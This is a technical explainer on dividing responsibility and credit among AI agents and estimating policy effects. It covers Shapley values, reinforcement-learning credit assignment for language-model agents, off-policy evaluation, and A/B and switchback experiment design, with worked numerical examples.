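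Changing only C's reaction or only B's own sale makes no difference, but changing both prevents the collapse, so the separate effects do not add up to the total. The decomposition in the 2024 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues ensures that the parts add up by measuring the remainder as the difference between versions 3 and 1, which here attributes the whole effect to B's own sale. Using version 4 instead of version 3 would attribute all of it to C's reaction. Both calculations are valid, so the split depends on which change is made first.

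The same thing happened in their simulated sepsis cases. For 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a patient, they measured the effect that passed through the clinician's later decisions and the effect that passed through the AI's. The sum of the two differed from the effect through both by up to 95%, whereas Shapley shares are defined so that they always add up to the total.

Such a split can inform a judgment about blame. In the sepsis case described earlier, the paper suggests that the clinician should get 73.5% of the blame for not overriding the AI, rather than all of it, if nobody could expect the clinician to foresee how the AI would respond to being overridden.

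### What the calculation costs

Testing each agent by itself requires one set of reruns per agent. Exact Shapley shares require one set for every possible group of agents: 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. With 20 continuations per group to average out chance, ten agents need about 20,000 reruns. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such methods also become rapidly more difficult as the number of messages and components grows. Randomly sampling some of the orders in which agents can join the group requires far fewer reruns, and in Sharma's payment system the sampled results were within 2% of the exact ones.

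Searching for Halpern–Pearl causes also takes a lot of computation, because any combination of actions might be a cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) tests a faster search on card games. For a game of Euchre with ten cards per player, checking every combination of up to four actions could take more than 10 billion simulated steps. The faster search tries promising combinations first and skips those that cannot change the result. It found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps.

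That test assumed that the investigator knew every chance event in the game. When the researchers had to infer these events from the record, errors remained in many games because more computing power cannot replace the missing information. This happened even when the search was long enough to give exact results for the inferred events.

### Every division depends on a convention

The strongest objection to all these numbers is that they depend on assumptions that the facts do not settle. The table shows how the results for the three sellers change when one assumption changes at a time and sales stay the same.

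| Assumption | But-for causes | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent would otherwise have sold nothing | A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A would otherwise have sold one unit | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| C sells only if B does | A and B | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| B and C count as one agent | A and the pair | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The second row changes the baseline, which is what an agent would have done instead. If A had to sell at least one unit to meet an obligation, this baseline is more reasonable than selling nothing. The last row matters because a company can often run the same software as one agent or as several. A company that owned B and C would owe $300,000 if they counted as one agent but only $200,000 if they counted as two.

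A baseline is also necessary when chance plays a part. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that reach a snowy junction, don't brake and crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have had a 20% chance of sliding into the junction and the second a 60% chance. To calculate Shapley values, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group under consideration does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 12% chance that both cars would have slid into the junction even if both had braked.

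The first car gets a larger share because its braking was more likely to work. This seems fair if the snow alone explains the difference. But if the second car had worn tires that its owner should have replaced, a model that included the tires could reverse the ranking.

Leaving a cause out of the model can be worse than choosing a doubtful baseline. In 365 of Sharma's simulated losses, the cause was a delayed or missing message. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all of these losses, $114,383 in total, to the agent, and correcting the actions it identified recovered none of the money. The method could not have identified the cause, because its model had no variable for the messages. The agents were fixed scripts and Sharma generated the faults, so the amounts do not show how common such errors are in real payment systems. Sharma also avoids the word "share", because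 some faults reduced the loss and so received negative amounts.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that the answer depends on the model and considers this an advantage. People who disagree about a cause then have to argue about which model better describes the situation, as they already do in court. Mu and Najib also do not present their method as the definitive account of responsibility.

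A convention can still be fair if the parties agree on it before they know who will benefit. Companies whose agents trade in the same market could decide in advance what each agent's baseline is, whether agents with the same owner count as one, and which outside faults the model has to include. After a loss, they would use these same rules to calculate everyone's share.

Without such an agreement, an investigator can calculate the shares under several reasonable assumptions and report the range. In the table, A's share of the collapse ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, which is too wide a range to determine how much A should pay. But no other agent's share is larger than A's under any of the four assumptions.

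## Estimating what an action contributes on average

Replays and Shapley shares start from one outcome and work back to its causes. Programs that learn from rewards instead need to know which actions tend to lead to good results, so they give each action credit, a share of the later result that is usually averaged over many runs. Training produces these estimates as a by-product, so an investigator may be tempted to use them to explain a single incident.

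Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem of assigning credit to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A chess player, for example, makes dozens of moves but gets only one result. Richard Sutton wrote his 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, on the version of the problem in which decisions follow one another in time.

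The survey by Pignatelli and colleagues defines the task as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Researchers still measure influence in different ways. The usual measures are fairly easy to learn, but they capture only statistical associations between actions and outcomes. Measures of causal influence are more reliable when the environment changes, but an agent can rarely learn them from recorded data alone.

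### Values and advantages

The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the run:

Z_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a loss that appears 500 steps after an action counts for only 0.7% of its size, so discounted estimates of an action's contribution can miss damage that takes many steps to appear.

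V(s) is the average return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the agent's average choice in that state.

Suppose a delivery agent earns $100 if a parcel arrives on time and nothing if it is late. In the evening, the agent can reserve a backup van for $20. The next morning, the main van breaks down in 30% of runs. An agent with a reservation can then send the backup van or wait for a repair, which makes the parcel late. The agent's policy is to reserve in half of all runs and, after a breakdown, to use the reserved van 90% of the time. Without discounting,

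Q(reserve) = −20 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = $77

Q(don't reserve) = 0.7 × 100 = $70

V is the average of the two, $73.50, so reserving has an advantage of +$3.50. The table shows what happens when the agent's policy changes but the vans and prices stay the same.

| Reserves | Uses the reserved van | Q(reserve) | V | Advantage of reserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% of the time | $77 | $73.50 | +$3.50 |
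| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | $65 | $67.50 | −$2.50 |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | $77 | $76.30 | +$0.70 |

In the second row, reserving becomes a mistake because the agent so often wastes the van afterwards. Any statement of an action's credit must therefore specify the policy the agent follows later. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a key, which is useless to an agent that never opens the door.

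Reserving is as useful in the third row as in the first, but its advantage in the third row is close to zero because the agent nearly always reserves. A mistake the agent nearly always makes also has an advantage close to zero, so an investigator can miss it. Comparing two specific actions directly avoids this problem. In both rows, reserving is worth $7 more than not reserving.

### What hides an action's effect

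Delay is the most familiar of the three difficulties that Pignatelli and colleagues describe. An action may bring a benefit only after further steps, as with the key and the door. Or it may determine the result immediately, although the result appears much later. In the second case, a learning program has to ignore the irrelevant decisions in between, even though they are closer in time to the result.

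Other actions have little influence on the outcome. Chance may dominate what happens next, or success may be possible only in a few rare situations. Most runs then contain no information about the action, however long one waits for the result. This differs from delay, since an action with a delayed effect may matter in every run.

Credit is also hard to learn when many routes lead to the same state or outcome. In chess, reaching the same position through different orders of moves is called a transposition. If ten suppliers can all deliver a part on time, choosing any one deserves little credit because the others would have done as well. Learning programs often stop exploring after they find a few good routes, so their estimates for the others stay poor. These poor estimates also distort the advantages of the actions the programs do take, because V averages over every action the agent might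 choose.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose we want to measure an action's average effect by running the agent many times with the action and many times without it. Let d be the difference between the two average returns, divided by the standard deviation of the return. The number of runs needed in each group, or arm, is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d (the power).

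| Effect in standard deviations | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Running both arms in the last row would take 860 years at one run a day. Such small effects are normal for agents that make many decisions. If a result is the sum of 40,000 equally important choices, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, changing one choice shifts the result by 0.01 standard deviations. The van reservation's $7 effect is easier to detect, taking about 380 runs per arm, because a single decision has a large influence on a short run.

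### Getting more out of each run

Before 2025, researchers had already developed several ways to learn credit from fewer runs. The oldest is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts on Monday that Saturday has a 50% chance of rain and raises this to 75% on Tuesday. The forecaster can already learn that Monday's forecast was probably too low, without waiting for Saturday. An agent does the same with its estimates of V. After each step from state s to state s′, it moves the old estimate a little towards the new one:

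V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here R is the reward for the step, and α determines how far the estimate moves.

Temporal-difference learning can filter out luck. In Sutton's example, a player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to one known to lose 90% of the time, but then happens to win. A method that learns only from final results would rate the new position as a winning one. Temporal-difference learning rates it as bad because of what usually follows. This relies on the estimate for the next state being sound and the description of the state including everything relevant.

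The simplest version is slow. If the only reward comes at the end, credit moves back one step per run, so it takes 100 runs to reach the first of 100 actions. Sutton's more general version also updates earlier estimates, with a weight of λ^k for a state k steps back. With λ = 0.9, a state 50 steps back gets a weight of 0.5%. These weights reflect how recent a state is, whether or not it helped cause the reward. If an agent picks up the key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then reaches the goal, the last bit of wandering gets more credit than picking up the key.

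RUDDER, a method from 2019, redistributes a delayed reward instead. A neural network learns to predict the final return from the part of the run seen so far, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its reward. If the predicted return jumps from 20 to 60 when the agent picks up the key, the pickup immediately receives a reward of 40. This works well for delayed rewards if the network predicts accurately, but chance events also change the prediction. If the delivery agent has no reservation and the main van breaks down, the predicted return falls from $70 to zero, and the method records a loss of $70 at that step, although the agent did nothing at that step.

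Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, works backwards from the result. It compares how often the agent takes an action with how often it turns out to have taken that action in runs with the same result:

credit = [1 − P(action)/P(action given the return)] × return

Both probabilities are for the state in which the agent acted. Suppose an on-time delivery counts as 1 and a late one as 0, ignoring the cost of the van. The delivery agent reserves in 50% of all runs, but in 58% of the runs where the parcel arrives on time. Reserving therefore gets a credit of about 0.14 in each on-time run and 0 in each late one. The average over all runs with a reservation is 0.135. This equals the advantage, which is the on-time rate with a reservation (97%) minus the overall on-time rate (83.5%). The formula needs accurate hindsight probabilities, which are hard to learn for rare results.

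### Taking luck out of the comparison

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to separate an action's effect from the effects of outside events and the agent's later actions. The method learns which facts about the rest of a run help predict the return but contain no information about the action. It then compares the return with the average return for runs in which those facts were the same.

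In the delivery example, the breakdown is such a fact, because the main van is equally likely to break down with or without a reservation. After a breakdown, the average return is $70 with a reservation and nothing without one, so reserving has an advantage of +$35. If the van runs normally, the average return is $80 with a reservation and $100 without one, so the advantage is −$10. The average of the two advantages, weighted by how often breakdowns happen, is +$3.50, as before.

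The credit in individual runs becomes much less noisy. An agent that makes no reservation and has no breakdown earns $100, which is $26.50 more than V. Most of that difference is luck, because the agent did only $10 better than the average for runs without a breakdown. Mesnard and colleagues proved that their approach reduces the variance of training updates, as long as the chosen facts contain no information about the action. The breakdown would fail this condition if drivers took less care of the main van whenever a backup was available.

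With a simulator, one can also compare two versions of the same run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces randomly chosen actions in a recorded run with actions drawn from a baseline policy. The difference in return between the two versions, combined over different choices of actions to replace, gives each action a Shapley value.

They tested the method on a 100-step task in which only the first action matters. The right choice raises the average final reward by 1, while every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Without discounting, the effect is 0.01 standard deviations of the total reward. The new method learned the right choice in all 1,000 training runs, while REINFORCE and PPO, two standard learning algorithms, learned it in about 58% and 5% of runs. The new method used twice as many simulated steps per episode because it simulates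 a second version of the episode for comparison.

In another test, an agent chooses between a branch where its last action decides the reward and one where a coin toss does. None of the older methods that Li and colleagues examined gave fully correct credit. Yet several of them learned to choose the right branch at least as reliably as the new method when the rewards contained no added noise, so an agent can evidently learn good behavior from incorrect credit.

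The benefit of comparing two versions of a run, one with the action and one without, depends on whether chance events turn out the same way in both. Li and colleagues describe a task where the reward is 0 or 100, depending on a coin toss, plus 1 if the agent takes a certain action. Detecting the action's effect from separate runs would take about 39,000 runs with the action and as many without it. If the coin falls the same way in both versions, a single pair of runs is enough to measure the effect exactly.

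Their general procedure, however, keeps the recorded chance events only where the state and action match the original run, and draws new ones wherever they differ. Under that rule, the coin would be tossed again, losing the precision. Li and colleagues point out that their assumption restricts only how a causal model represents the environment, not the environment itself. This is harmless for training because the averages stay the same, but it leaves open the same question about a single run as the choice between the Gumbel-max model and its rivals.

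### Credit for single turns of a language-model agent

The problem is larger for language-model agents, whose runs are long and often earn only one reward, a 0 or 1 at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers published since January 2024, describes typical runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn is one response from the model, often with a tool call, followed by the environment's output. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

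A common training method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the average of the group. If two runs out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25 before rescaling. Every turn and token in a run gets the same score. As Zhang notes, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

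Researchers have looked for finer comparisons since 2025. GiGPO (2025) groups similar states from different runs and compares the actions the agent took in them. *TreeHCA* (2026) points out that such alternative actions may be scarce where decisions matter most. Its method therefore creates them by continuing a run in several ways from intermediate points, and scores each turn by how the continuations end. Because it uses hindsight to select branches, it reweights the results to keep the selection from biasing them.

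*TRACE* (2026) divides runs at tool calls, since each call changes what the agent knows. An investigator will usually want the same unit, because the agent also affects the outside world through tool calls. Training also requires assigning credit to individual tokens, because it adjusts the probability of each one. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first decides how much credit an action deserves and then divides this amount among its tokens without changing the total. *VETTA* (2026) uses one small network to estimate values for both turns and tokens, and combines each turn's advantage with corrections for individual tokens.

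These methods need training runs, and often extra continuations as well. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, estimate an advantage without either, by comparing a trained model with an earlier version of itself:

advantage = β·log(probability after training/probability before training)

The constant β reflects how strongly training penalized departures from the earlier version. If training raised an action's probability from 10% to 40%, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, and its positive sign suggests that the action was good. Oh and colleagues tested this measure on five benchmarks with four families of models. On the Who&When failures, it was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically to find the faulty step.

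The formula is exact only if the trained model is already optimal for its training objective, and someone investigating a failure has some reason to doubt that it is. If the earlier version is too different from the trained model, the ratio mostly reflects general changes in how the model writes, and if it is too similar, there is hardly any signal. Many companies do not publish the intermediate versions that an outsider would need.

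*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers still evaluate training methods mainly by whether whole runs succeed. A higher success rate shows that the credit was useful for training, but not that it went to the right turns. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, but only 10 address information missing from the agent's recorded history, and 7 address agents that change one another's behavior.

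### From average credit to a single incident

Credit used for training only has to be right on average, because errors in individual runs cancel out over many updates. Suppose a delivery agent made no reservation and the parcel arrived late. If an on-time delivery scores 1 and a late one 0, the hindsight formula gives the missing reservation a credit of 0 in this run. If they score 0 and −1, which expresses the same preference, the credit is −0.45. Over all runs without a reservation, the credit averages −0.135 under either scoring, so the agent learns the same thing from both, but someone investigating this one parcel would get a different answer depending on the scoring.

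The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Li and colleagues calculated credit for a simulated agent that picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random behavior, nearly all the steps got about equal credit. When it was a policy that walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit. Yet they prove that the baseline does not change the average direction of the training update.

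Even a perfect estimate of an action's average effect may not match its effect in any actual run. Reserving the backup van is worth $7 more on average than not reserving it, but in each run the reservation either gains $80, as in the 27% of runs where the main van breaks down and the agent uses the backup, or costs $20. Determining what the reservation did on a particular morning requires knowing whether the main van broke down, which the advantage doesn't show.

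Zhang proves that missing information can even reverse the sign of the credit. To illustrate the proof, suppose a warning light comes on in half of all runs, the agent restarts a server exactly when the light is on, and every run ends well. The log records the restarts but not the light. If each restart saved a failing server and would not have harmed the others, always restarting would produce a success rate 50 percentage points higher than never restarting. If the servers with a warning would have recovered anyway and a restart would have crashed the others, always restarting would lower the success rate by 50 points. The logs are the same in both cases, however many runs they contain.

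Restoring the state from before the action solves this problem because the hidden light is the same in both branches. Zhang proves that the average difference between such branches is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, as long as both use the same later policy, time limit, scoring and treatment of chance. Scores from a value network need checking against the results of such branches, as a judge's answers do. Zhang also proposes that every claim about credit come with a card that states the action, the alternative to it, the evidence and a test that could prove the claim wrong.

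Old averages also become less useful when the environment changes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) notes that past experience becomes irrelevant for judging current actions in completely chaotic or rapidly changing environments. If a new garage has reduced breakdowns from 30% to 10%, Q(reserve) becomes −20 + 90 + 9 = $79 and Q(don't reserve) becomes $90. Not reserving is now better, but an advantage learned from last year's records would still favor reserving.

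Up-to-date credit can help answer a different question about a single run: whether the agent chose sensibly given what it could know at the time. On a morning when the main van runs normally, the reservation wastes $20. It was still the better choice, because there was a 30% chance of a breakdown and the agent usually sends the backup. A reviewer who penalized the reservation would be teaching the agent to stop reserving.

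## Comparing policies from logs and in live experiments

Without a trustworthy simulator, there are two ways to find out whether a different policy would have done better on average. An investigator can reweight the old policy's logged records, or the company can run both policies in the real system and compare the results.

### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average return of one policy from trajectories that another policy produced. It compares whole policies, whereas an advantage concerns a single action. The basic method is importance sampling.

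Suppose a purchasing agent makes 100 decisions per run, each between suppliers A and B, and picks either with probability 0.5. A proposed new policy would pick A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each recorded choice of A gets the ratio 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each choice of B gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weight of a run is the product of these ratios over all its steps:

w = product of (new policy's probability of the action)/(old policy's probability of the action)

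Multiplying each run's return by its weight and averaging over all runs gives an estimate of the new policy's expected return. The estimate is right on average because runs that the new policy would produce more often than the logged policy did count for more.

However, the weights become very unequal. A run with 50 choices of A has a weight of 0.13, while a run with 60 has a weight of 7.5 and so counts 58 times as much. The second moment, the average of the squared weight, measures this inequality. For one step it is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. The second moments of the steps multiply, so the second moment for a whole run is about 50 after 100 steps and 2,550 after 200.

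*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes a common warning sign, the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or roughly the number of runs divided by the second moment of the weights. By this measure, a thousand recorded runs of 100 steps are equivalent to about 20 runs of the new policy. The table shows how many recorded runs it takes to match 100 runs of the new policy if returns and weights are roughly unrelated.

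| Decisions per run | Second moment | Recorded runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 710 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 255,000 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave the problem its name. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proved that under mild conditions the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. It also proved that the weighted return of a single run almost surely shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, although its average across runs stays correct.

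This makes the error easy to overlook. In the example, the typical weight falls by about 2% a step, and only rare runs with enormous weights keep the average at 1. Over 500 decisions, the new policy would typically choose A about 300 times. The old policy chooses A that often in only about one run in 200,000. A log of 1,000 runs almost certainly contains no such run, so if returns are positive, the estimate will usually be far too low. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1.

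Language-model agents are a hard case because each action is a text with its own probability. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) found that the logarithm of a run's weight reached ±18 on the least extreme of four benchmarks and ±35 on the most extreme. A logarithm of 35 means a weight of about 1.6 quadrillion, so a single run could outweigh all the others combined.

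Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs often reduces the variance, as does weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it. But in general the variance still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Capping the largest weights keeps the variance down but biases the estimate. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction of the return and use the weighted records only to correct the model's errors, so they depend less on the weights if the model is accurate.

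### Weighting states instead of whole runs

Two policies can choose very different sequences of actions and still spend their time in much the same situations. Liu, Tang and colleagues use this fact to avoid the long product. They give each step its own weight:

step weight = (new policy's share of time in the state)/(old policy's share) × (new probability of the action)/(old probability)

Their example is an agent that walks around a circle of states. Suppose the old policy steps clockwise 60% of the time and the new one steps counterclockwise 60% of the time. In the long run, both visit every state equally often, so the ratio of their visit frequencies is 1 and a step's weight is just the action ratio. The second moment of that weight is 1.17 however long the run lasts, while the second moment of a whole-run weight would be about 5 million after 100 steps.

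The gain depends on several assumptions. The recorded state has to include everything that affects what happens next, and the old policy has to visit every state that the new one would. The method also needs a stable long-run pattern of visits, which a stock that grows without limit does not have. Finally, the investigator has to estimate the first ratio from the same records, and errors in that estimate bias the result.

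Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed that if the ratios are bounded and known exactly, the variance grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Since the total return usually grows in proportion to the number of steps, the relative error need not increase. State-based weights are useful mainly for long runs. In a two-step example that Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed, the variance was 0.32 with state-based weights and 0.23 with whole-run weights, even though the ratios were exact.

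They also describe an environment in which the first decision permanently puts the agent on one of two paths, only one of which gives any reward. The old policy chooses between them at random, and the new one always takes the rewarded path. Even with perfect ratios, the estimate from each run is either zero or twice the correct value. Longer runs don't improve the estimate, because each run contains only one decision that matters.

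In such cases, the investigator can try counting only the decisions that matter. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) leaves out of the product any state where the choice of action hardly affects the return. If only 20 of the purchasing agent's 200 decisions matter, the second moment falls from 2,550 to 2.2. This method consistently reduced the variance in the paper's tests in four simulated environments. But the investigator has to identify the unimportant states from the records, and leaving out an important one by mistake biases the estimate.

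### What the records do not contain

Suppose a customer-service agent always answers customers itself, and a new policy would hand 10% of them to a human. Every recorded answer gets the weight 0.9/1 = 0.9. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size equals the size of the log, yet the log contains no information about how handovers turn out. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a high effective sample size does not guarantee coverage of what the new policy does. Here, the gap shows up in the average weight, which is 0.9 rather than 1. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more trajectories from the old policy does not help, because that policy never takes the missing actions.

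*Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that generating text costs little, while grading it is expensive. If an agent gives only single answers, the company can have the new version answer the recorded requests and pay people to grade a sample. This does not work for later turns of a conversation, because the customer's recorded replies were written in response to the old agent.

A deeper problem is that parts of a language-model agent's surroundings never appear in the log, and the agent usually acts on its whole history. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) describes a "curse of memory", in which the amount of data one leading method needs can grow exponentially with the length of the history that a policy uses. The paper shows that less data is needed if the past quickly stops affecting the system and the policies.

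*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two systems that are almost impossible to tell apart using only the old policy's records. The number of runs any estimator needs grows exponentially with the length of each run, even if the investigator has complete descriptions of both systems and only has to decide which one produced the data. This is a worst case, and real systems may be easier. The proof also applies only to fixed records, so a live experiment might settle the question quickly.

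### Controllers that hide their own effect

A company's records may show no relationship between an agent's actions and the outcome precisely because the agent does its job well. Suppose an agent cools a server room, and

temperature = target + heat from the servers − cooling + small random variation

with heat and cooling both measured in degrees. If the agent always sets the cooling equal to the heat, the two cancel, and only the random variation is left. The correlation between cooling and temperature is zero, although the room would overheat without the cooling. If the agent removes only 90% of the heat, both cooling and temperature are highest when the servers are busiest, so the records appear to show that cooling warms the room.

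Many methods for finding causes in data assume Faithfulness, which means that variables with no correlation have no causal connection. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) shows that control systems systematically violate this assumption, whether or not they are at equilibrium.

Including server heat in the analysis does not help when the control is perfect, because heat and cooling always move together and no calculation can separate their effects. Importance sampling also fails, because the agent never chooses a different amount of cooling for the same heat.

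The remedy is to add small random changes to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each reading and sets the cooling 0.1°C higher or lower than it otherwise would. If the other random variation in the readings has a standard deviation of 0.2°C and the room responds before each reading, 400 independent readings measure the resulting 0.2°C difference with a standard error of 0.02°C. A company that builds these random changes into an agent from the start, and records their probabilities, will have much more useful logs after an incident.

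An experimenter who changes the temperature from outside may learn less than expected, because the agent works against the change. If someone opens a window, the temperature may hardly move. *When causation does not imply correlation* recommends testing for this reaction by disturbing the system and looking for a variable that stays nearly constant although the disturbance should have changed it. Anything that changed in the opposite direction at the same time, such as the cooling, may be the agent's action.

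### Backtests in a world that does not react

A backtest runs a new policy on recorded data, such as last year's prices or sales, and calculates what the policy would have earned. It assumes that the data would have been the same under the new policy. This is reasonable for weather records, since a heating agent doesn't affect the weather, but wrong for anything that responds to the agent.

The shop with the ordering and pricing agents sold 1,700 units in its losing quarter, 1,200 of them in discount weeks. Suppose somebody uses these sales to backtest a policy of always charging $10 and keeping enough stock. With a margin of $2 a unit, the backtest would show a profit of $3,400. But at $10, customers would have bought only 100 units a week, or 1,300 over the quarter, for a profit of $2,600. The backtest overstates the profit because it counts all the discount sales as if they would also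 have happened at full price. A backtest in financial markets has the same error if it lets an agent trade any quantity at the recorded price, because large orders move prices.

Backtesting the old policy and comparing the result with what it actually earned is a weak check. The recorded data already include the environment's responses to the old policy, so the two figures will agree even if the backtest ignores all such responses. A better test is whether a backtest on data from before an earlier policy change correctly predicts the results after it. If it does, there is some reason to trust the method for changes of similar size.

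### When a controlled experiment misleads

In an ordinary experiment, or A/B test, a company applies the new policy to a random half of its users, sellers or products and compares the two halves. This removes the problem of hidden conditions, but it assumes that treating one unit does not affect the others. Such effects between units are called interference.

Suppose 100 buyers each buy one item from one of two equal groups of sellers, and each group normally makes 50 sales. An AI agent starts writing advertisements for one group, and ten buyers switch to that group. A test comparing the groups would show 60 sales against 40, a gain of 50%. But the agent only moved sales between the groups, so the total is still 100. It would also be 100 if the agent wrote advertisements for every seller.

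LinkedIn met this problem in its advertising markets, where advertisers have fixed budgets. If an advertiser already spends its whole $100, better matching of advertisements to members cannot increase its spending. An A/B test will still show a gain, because the money moves to the treated members. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) reports that ignoring interference typically overestimated effects by one to two times.

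Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022) proved in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* that, in large markets where a platform matches supply with demand, the ordinary test overestimates the effect of a change if the change pushes demand from all types of customer in the same direction. Interference can also make the test underestimate a benefit. If advertisements for one group of sellers attracted new buyers who also bought from the other group, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the true gain.

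LinkedIn solved this problem by randomly splitting its members into two halves, giving each half its own share of every advertiser's budget, and applying the new policy in only one half. In the example with 100 buyers, this would create two markets, each with 50 buyers and 50 sales, and comparing them would correctly show no effect. The method requires a budget that can be divided and a market large enough that each half behaves like the whole.

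Bright and colleagues instead correct the results of an ordinary test. Ride-hailing platforms often match drivers with passengers by solving an optimization problem, which also produces a shadow price for each type of request, the amount by which one more request would increase the total value. If every driver is busy, an extra request may add nothing, in which case its shadow price is zero. Valuing the extra requests at their shadow prices then removes the gain that appeared in the ordinary test. In a simulation based on New York taxi and ride-hailing data, the corrected estimate came close to the true effect. The method works only where the platform controls the matching and the new policy does not change the matching rule itself.

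### Switching the whole system on and off

A switchback experiment divides time into blocks and applies one policy to the entire system in each block, usually chosen by a coin toss, so that two policies never compete at the same time. Researchers used the method in the 1930s to test alternating diets on dairy cows, and companies now use it for prices, deliveries and ride-hailing. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) mentions that it has also been used to compare algorithms with humans at executing large financial trades.

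The main weakness is carryover, in which an earlier treatment still affects a later period. Suppose a platform earns $100 an hour under its old dispatching policy and $110 under the new one. After each switch, earnings stay at the previous level for an hour because the drivers are still where the previous policy left them. The platform tosses a coin every four hours to choose the policy. Half the blocks follow a block with the other policy, so the new policy earns $108.75 an hour on average and the old one $101.25, and the measured gain is $7.50 instead of $10. Discarding the first hour of each block, known as a burn-in period, gives the correct gain.

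Real carryover seldom ends so neatly. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2026) assume only that the influence of past actions fades exponentially, while outside conditions such as weather and demand may change in any way. Without carryover, the error would shrink like T^(−1/2) as the length of the experiment, T, increases, but with carryover the error of the standard design cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than T^(−1/3).

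The reason is a conflict over the length of the blocks. Let l be the block length and c₁ and c₂ constants that depend on the system. Then, roughly,

squared error = (c₁/l)² + c₂·l/T

The first term is the squared bias from carryover, which shrinks with longer blocks because carryover affects a smaller share of each one. The second term is the variance, which grows with longer blocks because there are fewer of them. The best compromise is a block length proportional to T^(1/3). The error is then proportional to T^(−1/3), so halving it requires an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carryover.

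A burn-in period removes most of the bias without such long blocks. If the burn-in's length grows with the logarithm of T, the error shrinks roughly as √(log T/T). Lengthening an experiment from 1,000 periods to a million then cuts the error by a factor of about 22, compared with 10 for the standard design.

This faster rate applies to the policy's effect in the periods that remain after the burn-in, and to the whole experiment only if the effect is about the same in the discarded periods. If switches always happen at eight in the morning, for example, the burn-in discards every morning rush hour. Hu and Wager propose a correction for this. When the coin gives the same policy twice in a row, the beginning of the second block is usable because the policy hasn't changed. This happens about half the time, so they count these observations double to represent the discarded ones. The corrected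 estimate achieves the faster rate for the whole experiment.

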